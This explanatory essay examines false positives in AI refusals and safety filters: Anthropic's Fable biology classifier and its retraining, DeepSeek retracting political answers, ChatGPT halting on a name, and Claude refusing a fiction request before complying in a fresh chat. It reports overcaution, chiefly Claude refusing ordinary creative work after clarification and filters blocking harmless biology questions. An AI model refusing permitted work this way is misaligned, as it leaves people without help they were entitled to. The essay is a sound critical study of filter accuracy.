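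The argument for a broad classifier is strongest in biology, where legitimate and dangerous work can look the same. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. An attacker can describe a weapons project as this kind of research. Anthropic argues that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable by weeks or months.

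The LessWrong commentator defends the trade-off from the user's point of view, arguing that a Fable that switches to Opus in 5% of sessions should be compared with having only Opus, because Anthropic wasn't going to release Fable without filters. This is convincing for a programmer who is interrupted now and then, but much less so for a biologist, who gained almost nothing from the launch.

Anthropic also had commercial reasons to release the model early. Goldman notes that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before. The filters then lost it some goodwill among the customers it wanted. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

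### What changed in August and September

Over several weeks that summer, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier to set out harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. On 7 August it announced that, in its own testing, biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85% across its products.

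Fable could now help most people who wanted to understand a lab result, a symptom or a biology lesson. Anthropic still sent dual-use questions, such as those on virology, to another model.

The 85% figure is more informative than screenshots. If the new classifier is right about the requests it lets through, about 85 of every 100 biology fallbacks before the update involved requests that Anthropic now considers safe for Fable to answer. The remaining 15 may also include mistakes. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't give a rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the update also let more dangerous requests through.

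In September Axios reported that Anthropic was promising 85% fewer interventions for medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. The biology figure is the same as in August and may describe the same update. At least part of the fall in cybersecurity interventions could come from a policy change described in the system card for Fable 5.1, which says Anthropic began to allow the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, as Opus 5 already could.

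A developer can reduce blocks by building a classifier that makes fewer mistakes, or by permitting a whole category of requests it used to block. A security engineer whose request now goes through won't care which it was. The difference matters to anyone judging the filter's accuracy, but percentages based on counts of blocks don't show which change was made.

### DeepSeek's disappearing answers

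Fable's users could usually see a second model's answer, but in January 2025 users of DeepSeek's app saw text disappear. The Guardian reported that a user in Mexico asked the app whether free speech was a legitimate right in China. The app began to show the model's reasoning, which mentioned the crackdown on protests in Hong Kong and the persecution of human rights lawyers. It then replaced the text with a suggestion to talk about maths, coding and logic instead.

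Here the chatbot retracted its answer to an ordinary question, and the user lost everything they hadn't copied or remembered. The only explanation given was that the chatbot was unsure how to approach this type of question, which is hard to believe because it had just written several paragraphs in response.

Wired traced such withdrawals to DeepSeek's own service, since the same model did not withdraw its answers in this way when other companies hosted it. The likely cause was therefore a separate filter. Chinese regulations restrict political content, and Dai and colleagues later found a high refusal rate on topics sensitive in China, which is consistent with those restrictions. The filter was probably working as DeepSeek intended, so the withdrawals wouldn't be false positives by the company's own standards, even if they looked wrong to the person asking.

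Retraction also reveals more than an input block would. The user in Mexico would have learned only that the subject was off limits if a notice had appeared straight away, but instead also learned roughly what the model would have written about it.

### The name that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT couldn't write the name "David Mayer". It would begin an answer, stop at the name and display an error message that it was unable to produce a response. Ars Technica reported that the error ended the chat session and that other names had the same effect, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over false statements ChatGPT made about him.

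The error message did not include a reason, so users speculated. One popular theory was that David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, had asked OpenAI to remove him. OpenAI then told The Guardian that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged the name and that it was working on a fix.

Someone making an ordinary request, such as for a letter to a colleague called David Mayer, would have received only part of the letter and been unable to continue the conversation. Once the story spread, many people tried tricks to make ChatGPT write the name. These looked like jailbreak attempts, but no policy banned the name, and OpenAI agreed that it should have appeared.

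This is about as strong as evidence from users gets, because other users could reliably reproduce the fault by typing the same two words, and the company confirmed the cause. Most wrong refusals are harder to confirm.

### Refused in one chat and helped in the next

Android Authority's *I used to love Claude* (2026) describes one such refusal. The writer wanted help with a short story in which aliens deliver lost texts that cast doubt on some religious claims. Claude refused, saying it was uncomfortable presenting something that could affect a real religion as if it were fact. The writer replied that the story was fiction and that the aliens' evidence might turn out to be forged, but Claude still refused.

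The writer then entered the same prompts in a new conversation with the same model, Sonnet 5. This time Claude wrote the scenario without objecting.

This was ordinary creative work, and the model explained its refusal in its own words. The explanation seems to have been of little use, since addressing it made no difference and the writer got a different result only by starting again. The writer lost some time and a good deal of trust, and thought the inconsistency was worse than the refusal.

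Replies to the same prompt vary by chance, as with the *Encanto* story in Kireyev's logs, so this needn't mean that anything was broken. The first refusal may also have made later ones more likely, because the model reads the whole conversation, including its earlier refusals, each time it replies. Starting a new chat removes those refusals. If so, arguing with the chatbot, as most people would, can be the worst way to correct a mistaken refusal.

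The writer suspected that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards on every model to satisfy the government. The timing fits, but the story about aliens doesn't show it, because Sonnet agreed an hour or a day after refusing. A Fable classifier wouldn't explain the refusal either, since Sonnet gave a paragraph of argument for it. Fable's filter was involved in another example from the same article. The writer asked about the biology of an imaginary alien, Fable switched to Opus 4.8, and Opus answered a much narrower version of the question.

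The article includes evidence against its own complaint. In a later test with about half a dozen chats on difficult subjects, only one produced any real resistance. Even if these had been a random sample of the writer's chats, one in six would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 60%.

### Why complaints can't be turned into a rate

One reliable report proves that a chatbot can make a certain mistake. Measuring how often it does so also requires counting the similar requests it answered normally and the mistakes that nobody reported.

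If Fable had a million sessions a day and 5% of them involved a fallback, that would be 50,000 sessions. If Anthropic cut the rate to 0.05%, there would still be 500 a day, more than enough to fill a news article with ridiculous screenshots. A reader couldn't tell from the article which of the two rates was the real one.

The reports people share are also unusual. A blocked question about caterpillars spreads because it is funny. People have little reason to post when a debugging request goes to Opus and gets a decent answer, or when the filter correctly blocks a request. Most blocks may well be mistakes because harmful requests are rare, but the screenshots are not evidence of this.

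Some errors go unreported. Users complained about the biology filter within a day because they could see it. If Anthropic had not described the hidden safeguard in its system card, the engineers it affected might have kept blaming their own prompts. Few complaints may therefore mean that a product makes few mistakes, or that users don't notice them.

Anthropic's classifiers check everything that Fable reads, so even a genuine screenshot of a harmless question may leave out something earlier that triggered them. This is unlikely to explain the complaints about school biology, given how many there were and what Anthropic later admitted, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on any single complaint.

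Anthropic is far better placed than its users to measure this. It requires all traffic on Fable and Mythos to be kept for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false positives. Its reviewers could check a sample of fallbacks from those records and publish the error rate.
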